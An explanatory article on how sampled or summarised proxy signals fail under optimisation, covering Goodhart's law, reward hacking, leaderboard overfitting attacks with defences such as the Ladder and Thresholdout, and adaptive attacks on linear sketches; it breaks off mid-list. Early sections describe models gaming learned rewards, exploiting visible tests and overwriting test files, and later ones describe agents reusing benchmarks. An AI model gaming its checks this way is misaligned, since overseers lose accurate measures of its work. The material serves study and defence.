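# How proxy signals built from samples or summaries of data are exploited under optimisation

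## What sampled and summarised signals are, and how optimisation breaks them

A proxy signal is a measurement that stands in for a target, which is something people care about but cannot measure directly or find impractical to measure in full. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for knowledge. Software teams want programs that give the right result on every input, and they use test results as a proxy for that. Machine learning depends on proxies throughout, since training needs a number to increase and evaluation needs a number to report.

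A sampled signal is a proxy that covers only some of the cases. In a driving test, for example, the examiner watches a candidate on a few local roads for about half an hour and infers how the person will drive on all roads, in all weather. A summarised signal is a proxy based on a compressed version of the data. A restaurant's average star rating reduces hundreds of meals to one number, so a three-star average may come from a kitchen that is always mediocre or from one that pleases half its guests and makes the other half ill. In computing, the compressed version may be a hash (a short, fixed-length code calculated from a file), a sketch (a small table used to estimate facts about a large stream of data) or a single score from a learned model. Many signals are both sampled and summarised. A reward model, which learns to predict the answers people will prefer, reduces each answer to one number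 and learns how to do so from a limited batch of human judgements.

Such signals often work well until they come under optimisation pressure. This pressure is how strongly people or training procedures select or train candidates for a high proxy value. When it raises the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the target, the result is usually called reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, separates four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against pooling them into one rate. Tampering differs somewhat from the others, because a program that overwrites its own test file gets a perfect score however many tests the file held. The other mechanisms depend on what the sample or summary leaves out or gets wrong.

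### Collisions

A collision is a pair of inputs that differ in what matters but receive the same proxy value, like the two restaurants with three stars. If ten letters go into nine boxes, at least one box must hold two or more letters. By the same pigeonhole argument, any summary that maps many inputs to fewer values must give some inputs the same value. A 64-bit hash has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of only 100 by 100 pixels, so an average of 2^9,936 images share each hash value. A better hash function can change which images share a value, but it can't give every image its own.

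The same arithmetic applies to sampling. Suppose a program must meet 1,000 requirements, and 20 pass-or-fail tests each check a different one. Each requirement is either met or missed, so there are 2^1,000 possible combinations. Of these, 2^980 pass all 20 tests, but only one meets all 1,000 requirements.

The argument shows that some inputs must share a value, but not that those inputs differ in ways that matter. Some summaries are designed to give different inputs the same value. For example, two copies of a photograph saved at different quality should get the same fingerprint.

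Collisions do little harm when nobody has chosen the inputs for their score. If a hash spreads its values evenly, two unrelated images match by accident about once in 1.8 × 10^19 comparisons. Likewise, a developer who tried to meet all 1,000 requirements and passes 20 random tests has probably met most of the rest, because the same care went into tested and untested parts. A designer who checks the proxy on ordinary inputs will therefore correctly conclude that it is accurate on those inputs. But searching for high scores changes which inputs turn up. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a class of mistakes by automated judges can be too rare to show in an accuracy check and still dominate the outputs an optimiser ends up with.

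### Twenty tests for a thousand requirements

A program that meets 800 of its 1,000 requirements passes one random test with probability 0.8 and 20 random tests with probability 0.8^20, about 1.2% (1.1% if the examiner never repeats a test). The 20 tests therefore filter a single program fairly well. But if a developer submits 1,000 programs of this quality, about 12 will pass, each with a measured score of 100% and a true score of 80%. With only 60 candidates, there is an even chance that at least one passes.

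This kind of failure needs only selection. Nobody knew which requirements the tests covered or designed a program to exploit them. Selection can still be worth doing. If 10 of the 1,000 programs were fully correct and the other 990 each met 80% of the requirements, about 21 would pass and nearly half of those would be correct, compared with 1% before the test. The test would greatly improve the pool but still overstate its quality, because more than half of the programs that passed would not be fully correct.

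In known construction, a developer who has the list of 20 tests can write a program for those 20 cases and nothing else. It always passes, and it may fail the other 980 requirements. This requires white-box access, which means knowing how the proxy works as well as seeing its outputs. The examiner can remedy this here by drawing the 20 tests only after the developer has finalised the program. A program that meets just 20 requirements then passes only if the draw selects exactly those 20, and the odds against that are about 3 × 10^41 to one. Each of the 12 lucky programs also has only a 1.2% chance of passing a fresh draw.

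A developer with black-box access, who sees only scores, can often reach the same result by using the scores to work out what to build. The developer starts with one of the 12 lucky programs, switches off one of its 800 working features, submits the program, and checks whether the score drops, then restores that feature and tries the next. After 800 submissions, the developer knows all 20 tested requirements without having seen a test. Switching off features in groups and repeatedly halving the groups reduces the number of submissions to below 200. Submissions chosen in light of earlier scores are called adaptive queries, and there are formal results on how many can safely be answered from a fixed sample.

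Ordinary development can leak information in the same way, even when no one is probing on purpose. A holdout set is labelled data that a team keeps out of training to estimate performance. Wahi observes that even aggregate results on such a set carry information if the team repeatedly uses them to decide which version to keep or when to stop. The set then no longer provides an independent check, meaning a measurement of the target that played no part in the optimisation. A check can be independent in its cases or in its judge. New cases can expose a system that has memorised the old ones, but if the same biased judge marks them, they will miss a shortcut that works on that judge in every case. A second judge marking the old cases may catch the shortcut but miss the memorisation.

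Selection looks the mildest of the three routes, since the lucky programs still meet 80% of the requirements. It can do worse than that. Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies:

| Output | Probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
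| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. Under proxy A, which overrates the two rarest outputs, eight draws raise the average to 0.68, because the selected output is usually c. With 100 draws, the rare outputs appear often enough to be selected, and the average is 0.29, below that of a single draw. With more draws it approaches 0.10. For reward models, researchers plot this rise and fall against KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Under proxy B, which overrates the most common output, just two draws cut the average to 0.18. So an exploit need not be far from ordinary behaviour, and the selection procedure can exploit a flaw without containing any information about it.

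Knowledge of the evaluator can also matter, at least where training produces the exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once the model had also developed a measurable ability to predict what its evaluator would accept. This is consistent with the model learning to construct exploits from the evaluator's answers. However, Wahi's example shows that exploits do not always require this ability.

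### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and social scientists described the problem well before machine learning made it common. While discussing monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". According to Radix's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he described this as a throwaway remark. The shorter version now in use, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later.

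*What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities Goodhart described can be real, rather than flukes in the data, and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data was collected. If so, more data from the same period will not reveal this weakness, because all of it predates the optimisation pressure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart. Campbell's law reads: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. In another, a Soviet nail factory made its largest nails when its quota was set by weight and its smallest when the quota was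 set by number. The achievement test was a sampled signal, and total weight was a summarised one.

Neither law specifies a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure properly.
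- In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link, as a teacher does by simply altering the recorded grades.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the link to fail.

Their model of the regressional type is M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal. If G and the noise both vary around zero, with the same normal distribution, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected goal value of 2. This is what happened with the 12 lucky programs. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. In this model, a higher score still means a higher expected goal value, but the gain is smaller than the score suggests. Optimisation lowers the goal value only if something else also goes wrong.

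Manheim and Garrabrant's four types are based on why the link between proxy and goal fails, while the three routes are based on what information the optimiser had. A developer who writes code to pass 20 known tests is an adversarial case with white-box access. A training run that produces a rare, overrated output by chance may be an extremal case with no such information.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis and its limits

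The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) makes the most direct attempt to put compression at the centre of reward hacking, in an account it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The true value of an output depends on a rich set of features z, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator cannot measure z perfectly, so it returns a score C(z), where C is a compression operator. C gives many behaviours the same score, which sorts outputs into equivalence classes. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may fall into the same class, which makes them a collision in the sense used above.

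Under this hypothesis, three forces combine to produce hacking. Objective compression creates blind spots, where the score stays high while the true value falls. Optimisation amplification drives the system into those blind spots, because a high score takes less effort there than honest work would. Evaluator–policy co-adaptation then entrenches the blind spots as the evaluator and the system change in response to each other. Wang and colleagues apply this to both learned rewards and programmatic checks. Even unit tests, which look objective, reward a checkable final result regardless of how the system reached it.

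The survey overstates the case when it describes reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimising through such a bottleneck. Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, points out that a single number can hold all the ordering information a task needs. If the proxy equals the true value plus a nonzero constant, every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks the outputs exactly as the true value does, so best-of-n selection cannot systematically lower the true result, however many candidates it draws. A proxy becomes dangerous when lost or mistaken information changes the ranking and the optimiser can reach the outputs that are ranked wrongly.

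*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) appears to prove the opposite. It models quality as N dimensions, only K < N of which the evaluation measures, and gives the agent limited effort. The evaluation signal drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, and the true objective drives the rest. An unmeasured dimension therefore keeps only 1 − λ of its weight in the true objective, and the agent shifts effort away from it.

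For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, at its proper weight, and each grows with the square root of the effort it receives. Total value is highest when effort is split equally. When λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and total value is about 5% below its maximum. When λ is 0.9, the agent puts in 99%, and total value is about 23% below its maximum.

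The distortion occurs whenever an evaluation leaves out something valuable. But the proof assumes that the evaluation gives the K measured dimensions a positive weight and the others none. A score equal to the properly weighted sum of all N qualities also compresses N numbers into one, yet it distorts nothing. Wang and Huang have shown that qualities left out of an evaluation are neglected, which is a narrower result than their claim that distortion is inevitable under every finite evaluation.

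*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true value. A policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions, possibly at random. A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks single outputs correctly. For example, three outputs might have true values 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy values 0, 0.4 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle output has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0.4, while a coin toss between the worst and best outputs has an expected value of 0.5 on both. Switching to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Best-of-n selection would still be safe here, because it only compares single outputs. The paper proves that when all randomised policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every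 policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant, and so useless.

Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable proxies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the uncounted kitchen can at most cancel out a one-room difference, so the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

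The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 requirements, if they all matter equally and a program can meet any combination of them. A suite of 999 tests is unhackable, but a suite of 998 is hackable because a program that meets only one tested requirement outranks a program that meets only the two untested ones. With 20 tests, a program that meets only one tested requirement outranks a program that meets all 980 untested ones and no tested ones.

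By this definition the suites of 998 and 20 tests are both hackable, even though any developer would much rather have the larger one. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The outcome depends on which policies the optimiser can reach and how hard it searches, and Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting both in practice.

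## Competition leaderboards scored on a hidden test sample

In machine-learning competitions, participants publicly optimise a score computed from a sample of the test data, and the platform records every attempt. On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, the organiser publishes a training set with labels (the correct answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for each photograph) and a test set whose labels stay hidden. Participants submit predicted labels for the whole test set. Kaggle divides that set into a public and a private part, usually at random, without revealing which examples belong to which. During the competition, the leaderboard ranks teams by their best score on the public part. After the deadline, Kaggle releases the scores on the private part, which determine the winner.

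The target is accuracy on fresh data from the same source as the test set. The public and private parts of the test set are both samples of that data, but only the private part remains an independent check, because teams can tune their models to the public scores. Such tuning is known as adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point to numerous Kaggle forum posts about public scores that were inflated compared with the final ones. Kaggle's main defence at the time was to limit how often a team could submit, and it also rounded the scores.

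### The boosting attack

A participant can exploit the public score without looking at the data at all. Blum and Hardt describe an attack for tasks with two possible labels:

1. Generate k lists of labels by tossing a coin for each test example.
2. Submit each list and note its public score.
3. Keep the lists that were right on at least half of the public labels.
4. For each example, take the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the result.

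Suppose there are 4,000 public labels and the attacker submits 400 random lists. A random list is right on 2,000 public labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The attacker keeps the lists that score above half and takes a majority vote on each label. About 200 lists are kept, and they are right on about 2,025 public labels on average, or 50.6%. For each public label, an average of 101.3 of the 200 kept lists are right, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority is right on about 57% of the public labels. On fresh data, including the private part, the kept lists and their majority vote are still right only half the time on average.

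Choosing the best of the 400 lists would give a public score of about 52.3%. Pooling does better because it uses the little information in each score. The attacker doesn't need to know which examples are public, since only those examples affect which lists are kept. Only the last submission is an adaptive query, because the attacker can generate all the others before seeing any scores.

Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public labels. In the example, √(400/4,000) is about 0.32, and the inflation of 7 percentage points is a little under a quarter of that. Four times as many submissions would double the inflation to about 14 points, and four times as many labels would halve it. If the submissions are fixed in advance, the largest likely error grows only with √((log k)/n), so going from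 400 submissions to 400,000 increases it by about half.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) strengthens the attack with a small change. It reverses every label in the lists that score below half, so that they score above half, and then uses all the lists. With 1,000 public labels, this raises the public score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. Rounding the released scores offers little protection unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt's proof holds with errors of up to 1/√n in those scores, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, whereas Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place.

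### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, relies on the fact that a leaderboard needs to show only the best score so far. It compares each new score with the best one it has released. If the new score is better by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. For example, if η is 0.01 and a team's displayed best is 0.70, submissions that score 0.65 and 0.705 are both shown as 0.70, while one that scores 0.723 is shown as 0.72.

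The Ladder leaks little information because scores can't improve by a full margin very often. With a margin η of 0.1, a score can improve at most about ten times between 0 and 1. A list of which of the k = 400 submissions produced an improvement, and what the Ladder then displayed, contains everything the submissions revealed. By the paper's formula, (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η), this list takes about 168 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that gave the number of correct labels out of 4,000 for each submission could reveal up to about 4,800 bits.

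If the answers fit into 168 bits, there are at most 2^168 different submissions that a team following a given strategy could make. The chance that any particular one has a misleading score falls exponentially as the number of labels grows, so with enough labels, it is unlikely that any of them does. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of labels and k, the number of submissions made, appears only inside the logarithm. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even when nobody adapts to the scores.

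For ordinary competitions the guarantee is weak. With 4,000 labels, 400 submissions and a margin of 0.1, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within a little over 20 percentage points of the true score. That is about three times the error that the boosting attack causes on an unprotected leaderboard. Zheng calculates that an error of 0.01 would require about a million labels, and asks why an organiser with that many labels wouldn't give them to the participants for training. But the bound describes the worst case, and nobody had found an attack that reached it.

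The practical case for the Ladder therefore rests on experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, using the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences in error between two submissions, divided by √n. This amounts to a lenient significance test. They ran the boosting attack against it with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. The attack strongly inflated the score on the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's score was no further off than the luckiest of the random lists would have been by chance, even though the attack now used only the lists that had improved the displayed score. Few lists do so, because new records soon become rare in a random series. Among 400 random lists, only about seven would set a record even without a margin, so the attacker has about seven lists to pool instead of 200.

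They also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. In the top ten of the private ranking, the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public ranking the teams in fifth to seventh place changed order. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the ranking. Of the nine submissions just below the leader on the public board, only two had private scores significantly different from the leader's after correction for multiple comparisons. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard when participants are honest. The evidence that it stops a dishonest participant comes from the synthetic attack.

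### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, so a participant with M accounts can use M ladders and combine the results. Zheng shows that the error bound then grows to order (M log k/n)^(1/3). Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had suggested a variant that keeps one ladder for each rank instead of each team, so it doesn't depend on honest registration.

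Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either. Zheng describes an attack in which a participant submits a list of random labels from one account and the same list with one label changed from a second account. The ranks show which list is better. The participant then changes another label in the better list, submits it from the account that is behind, and keeps trying such changes until that account takes the lead. Each change of lead confirms a label, and repeating the process eventually makes the whole list correct. The Ladder's rounding prevents this because it shows nearly equal scores as a tie.

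The version of the Ladder without a chosen margin has its own weakness. Zheng starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros, and in each submission swaps a one with a zero. The margin is tiny because these submissions differ in only two places. If the swap corrects both labels, the score rises by 2/n while the margin is about 1.4/n, so the Ladder releases the new score, which confirms both labels. Correcting one label at a time would fail because the gain and the margin would both be 1/n. The formal guarantee covers only the Ladder with a fixed margin, so it does not rule out this attack.

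Small samples give competitors another way to exploit a leaderboard. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) examines biomedical contests, which may have data from only a few hundred patients. The researchers simulated 120 samples with 1,000 features, divided them into training, public and final sets of about 40 each, and shuffled the outcomes so that no feature could predict them. Their simulated attacker built one model per feature, submitted all 1,000, and kept the feature behind the last improvement on the leaderboard, which matched the public outcomes by chance. The attacker then combined that feature with each of the remaining 999, submitted those models, and again kept the feature behind the last improvement. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, but the expected error on the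 final set was still about 1, no better than always guessing the average.

Their variant, LadderBoot, adds noise by bootstrapping. It redraws the test examples at random, with replacement, and releases the average error over several redraws. With ten redraws, the noise made the last improvement hard to locate, but with 100 or 1,000 it was too weak to do so. Because the noise is new each time, an attacker can also average it out by submitting the same model repeatedly. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting identical or closely correlated submissions, or limiting the number of submissions, as Kaggle already did.

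### The reusable holdout and differential privacy

The Ladder can only track a best score, but researchers exploring a dataset ask many other questions, such as whether a variable predicts a disease or whether a model works for older patients. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a more general way, taken from privacy research, to limit what the answers reveal.

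A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit was meant to protect the person's privacy, but it also protects against overfitting. An analyst overfits by finding a pattern that holds in these records but not in the population, and can't do so if the answers hardly depend on any one record. The protection holds however the analyst uses the answers, because anything computed from a private output is equally private.

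A theorem in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, makes this precise for δ = 0. If an analyst uses an ε-differentially private procedure to choose a question whose answer for each record lies between 0 and 1, the average answer on n records differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 6e^(−ε²n). For 10,000 records and ε = 0.04, this bound is less than one in a million.

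Their algorithm, Thresholdout, applies the idea to a holdout set. The analyst has free access to the training data but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, such as how often a model is right, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

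For example, with a threshold of 0.04, a model that scores 90% in training and 88% on the holdout set would normally get the answer 90%, which tells the analyst only that the gap is small. A model that scores 90% and 75% would get an answer near 75% and use up one unit of the budget B. Up to logarithmic factors, the holdout set must be about √B times as large as the same number of questions would require if they were fixed in advance. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit the training data.

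The experiment imitates a common way to build a classifier. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records with 10,000 attributes, and the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label in training, dropped those whose correlation didn't also appear in the holdout set, and classified records by a vote of the rest. With 500 attributes, the ordinary holdout set gave an accuracy of over 63%. Although this is normal practice, it is close to the boosting attack, since it pools hundreds of chance correlations that appear in the holdout data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true value. In a second experiment, 20 attributes did predict the label slightly, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings were less strict than the proof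 requires, so the experiments support the method but do not confirm its formal guarantee.

If an algorithm answers adaptive questions with exact averages from a holdout set, the set's size must grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces this to roughly the square root of that number, so n records can support about n² questions. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better. Dwork and colleagues report that this result holds under cryptographic assumptions and for an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. For 4,000 records, n² is 16 million, so the limit matters more for automated search than for a human team. Inefficient algorithms can answer more questions, but their running time grows with the number of possible records, which is 2^100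 for records with only 100 yes-or-no attributes. The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid this limit because they don't give a fresh answer to every question.

### How much ordinary competitors overfit

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting by ordinary participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covered 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Participants got no feedback from the private part of the test set during a competition, so a model overfitted to the public part should score worse on the private part. They found little or no sign of this. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

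Most of the exceptions had other explanations. In a competition on decoding brain recordings, the test data came from seven people and the organisers hadn't split it at random, so the public and private parts differed from the start. Another competition had 209 public and 209 private examples, few enough for chance to produce a gap of several points.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their findings call into question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable, but this goes further than their data allows. Kaggle already restricted submissions, and it awarded prizes by the private score, so a team gained nothing in the final ranking by overfitting to the public part of the test set. The study found little overfitting under these rules, which doesn't show how much there would be without them.

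Academic benchmarks have fewer safeguards, because researchers can evaluate on the same published test set as often as they like. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks heavily used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same sources, similar dates and the same instructions for label checkers. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

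The pattern across models suggests that years of tuning to the old images did not cause this drop. If later models owed their higher scores to overfitting, their gains should be smaller on the new images, but they were larger. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was approximately 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test would improve from about 79% to 88% on the new one. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

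Chance can't explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one point. Recht and colleagues attribute it mainly to slightly harder images. When they chose only the easiest candidates for a new ImageNet test set, they reproduced the original accuracies almost exactly. Their method can't cleanly separate the effect of harder images from that of overfitting in any single model. The Kaggle study mostly avoids this problem because dividing the test data at random makes the public and private parts equally hard. Together, the two studies make a strong case that ordinary tuning by people did little damage.

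Several explanations are compatible with this. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, as the best entries in the photo-quality competition did, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer independent attempts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of automated research agents, reviews two more explanations. One is that tasks with many classes are harder to attack than yes-or-no tasks. The other, from Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, measures how much information an expert who had never seen results from the test set would need to rebuild the model. If the expert would need little, the model can reflect little of what is peculiar to the test data.

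A small lead may still not be real. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on test data as common practice, and notes that differences between published results can come purely from randomness or adaptive overfitting. The risk depends on how strongly the settings affect accuracy.

### Several criteria and automated developers

The idea that researchers run an informal Ladder assumes that they agree on what is best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examine leaderboards that report several criteria, such as performance on different tasks, and let users choose how to weight them. A submission that is mediocre overall may then be the best under some weighting, and a leaderboard that serves every user must reveal it. Suppose a leaderboard reveals each submission that no earlier one matches or beats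 on every criterion. Of 400 random submissions, it would reveal about seven with one criterion and about 154 with five that vary independently.

In the worst case, the test set needed provably grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the √k required for general adaptive questioning. A number of criteria proportional to log k is enough to reach that size. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with log k.

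They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule that sent some prompts to one strong model and the rest to another, and the final submission combined the promising rules by majority vote. They measured how often it ranked first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it released the full results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion. On HELM Lite, which has ten scenarios, the rate was under 1% under the first release rule and 99% under the second. The final submission did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

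The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and the records-only leaderboard set no minimum margin of improvement. On a second benchmark, HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut the rate from 56% to 8% for the single score, but only from 93% to 67% for several criteria. A larger margin lowers the rate further but hides some genuine progress. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. The reassuring studies of Kaggle and ImageNet can't answer that question because they concern single scores.

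Automated developers could make far more attempts than a human team. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers agents that repeatedly modify themselves and use the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Under its method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether each change was accepted. Even these decisions carry information, so REUSE divides the permitted probability of error among all possible histories of decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have about a million possible histories. If the permitted probability is 5% and each history gets an equal share, a standard bound requires about five times as many test examples as a single decision would at the same precision.

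## Data sketches and running samples that answer repeated queries

Databases and network monitors often receive more data than they can store, so they answer queries from a sketch, a small random summary of the data. The random choices behind the sketch stay fixed across queries, so each answer can reveal something about them, just as each leaderboard score can reveal something about the hidden labels. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how many adaptive queries (queries chosen using earlier answers) a sketch can handle before its answers become inaccurate.

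### Linear sketches and their collisions

A linear sketch compresses a vector v, a list of n numbers, into a much shorter list of k numbers, Av, where A is a matrix, or table of numbers, with k rows and n columns. Each number in Av is a weighted sum of the entries of v, with the weights given by one row of A. Suppose v records how many requests each of a million addresses has sent to a website. When address number 5 sends another request, the system adds the fifth column of A to the sketch, so it never has to store v. Two servers with the same A can add their sketches to get the sketch of their combined traffic.

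The system can use the sketch to estimate the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a given number of requests, the length is greatest when they all come from one address. The true length is the target, and the estimate is the proxy.

Anyone who knows the matrix A used to compute a sketch Ax can construct collisions, which are different vectors with the same sketch. Let A have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (11, 10, −10) both have the sketch (1, 0), since 11 − 10 = 1 and 10 − 10 = 0, but the first has length 1 and the second about 17.9. They differ by ten times (1, 1, −1), which A maps to zero, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a vector leaves its sketch unchanged. Every matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some nonzero vector to zero, so collisions can be constructed for it in the same way.

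The Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform multiplies a vector v by a random matrix A with k rows, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/k. The length of Av is usually close to the length of v, so it can be used as an estimate. With 10,000 rows, the estimate for a vector chosen independently of A is off by more than 10% with a probability below 1 in 10^42. Someone could therefore fix 10^40 vectors in advance, and with a probability of over 99% every estimate would be within 10%. The number of vectors that can be fixed in advance grows exponentially with k. But the calculation fails once anyone uses earlier answers to choose vectors, because those vectors then depend on A.

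### How the answers reveal a bad direction

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018), first presented in 2013, describes the first attack that works on every linear sketch. The attacker sees only the answers to its queries, not the matrix A or the sketches. The responder, the program that answers from the sketch, has an easier task than estimating a length. It must return "small" if the length is at most 1 and "large" if the length is at least some bound B, and it may return either in between.

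The attacker begins with vectors of independent normal random numbers. The sketch captures only the part of a vector that lies in the row space of A, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. In the small example, this is the plane through (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A responder judging the whole vector from this visible part tends to answer "large" when the part is long, so the vectors that receive this answer lean slightly towards the row space. With 100 rows and entries of variance 1, the squared length of the visible part averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the responder answers "large" for the half of the vectors with the longer visible parts, the average squared length of those parts is about 111.

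The attacker varies the overall scale of the vectors so that correct answers have to depend on the sketch. If all the vectors had roughly the same length, the responder could give the same answer every time and reveal nothing. Hardt and Woodruff prove that at some scale in the range, the lean towards the row space is big enough to use. The attacker then collects many vectors that got the answer "large" and computes the direction in which they vary most, which lies almost entirely in the row space. Like the boosting attack on leaderboards, this method combines many weak correlations into a strong one. After at most k rounds, the attacker knows all but a few of the directions the sketch measures. The attacker then avoids the known directions, which leaves the responder with so few useful numbers that it has to make mistakes.

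The attack succeeds unless the sketch has almost as many rows as columns, and unlimited computing power doesn't save the responder. It takes a number of queries polynomial in k and B, which could still be very large. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, bring this down to about k² for a fixed accuracy. Their covariance attack looks for one bad direction instead of the whole row space:

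1. Choose 40k + 1 coordinates. Pick one of them at random to carry a signal w, a number near 1, and fill the others with random noise whose total variance is fixed.
2. Send a round of such vectors and record each answer as +1 for "long" or −1 for "short".
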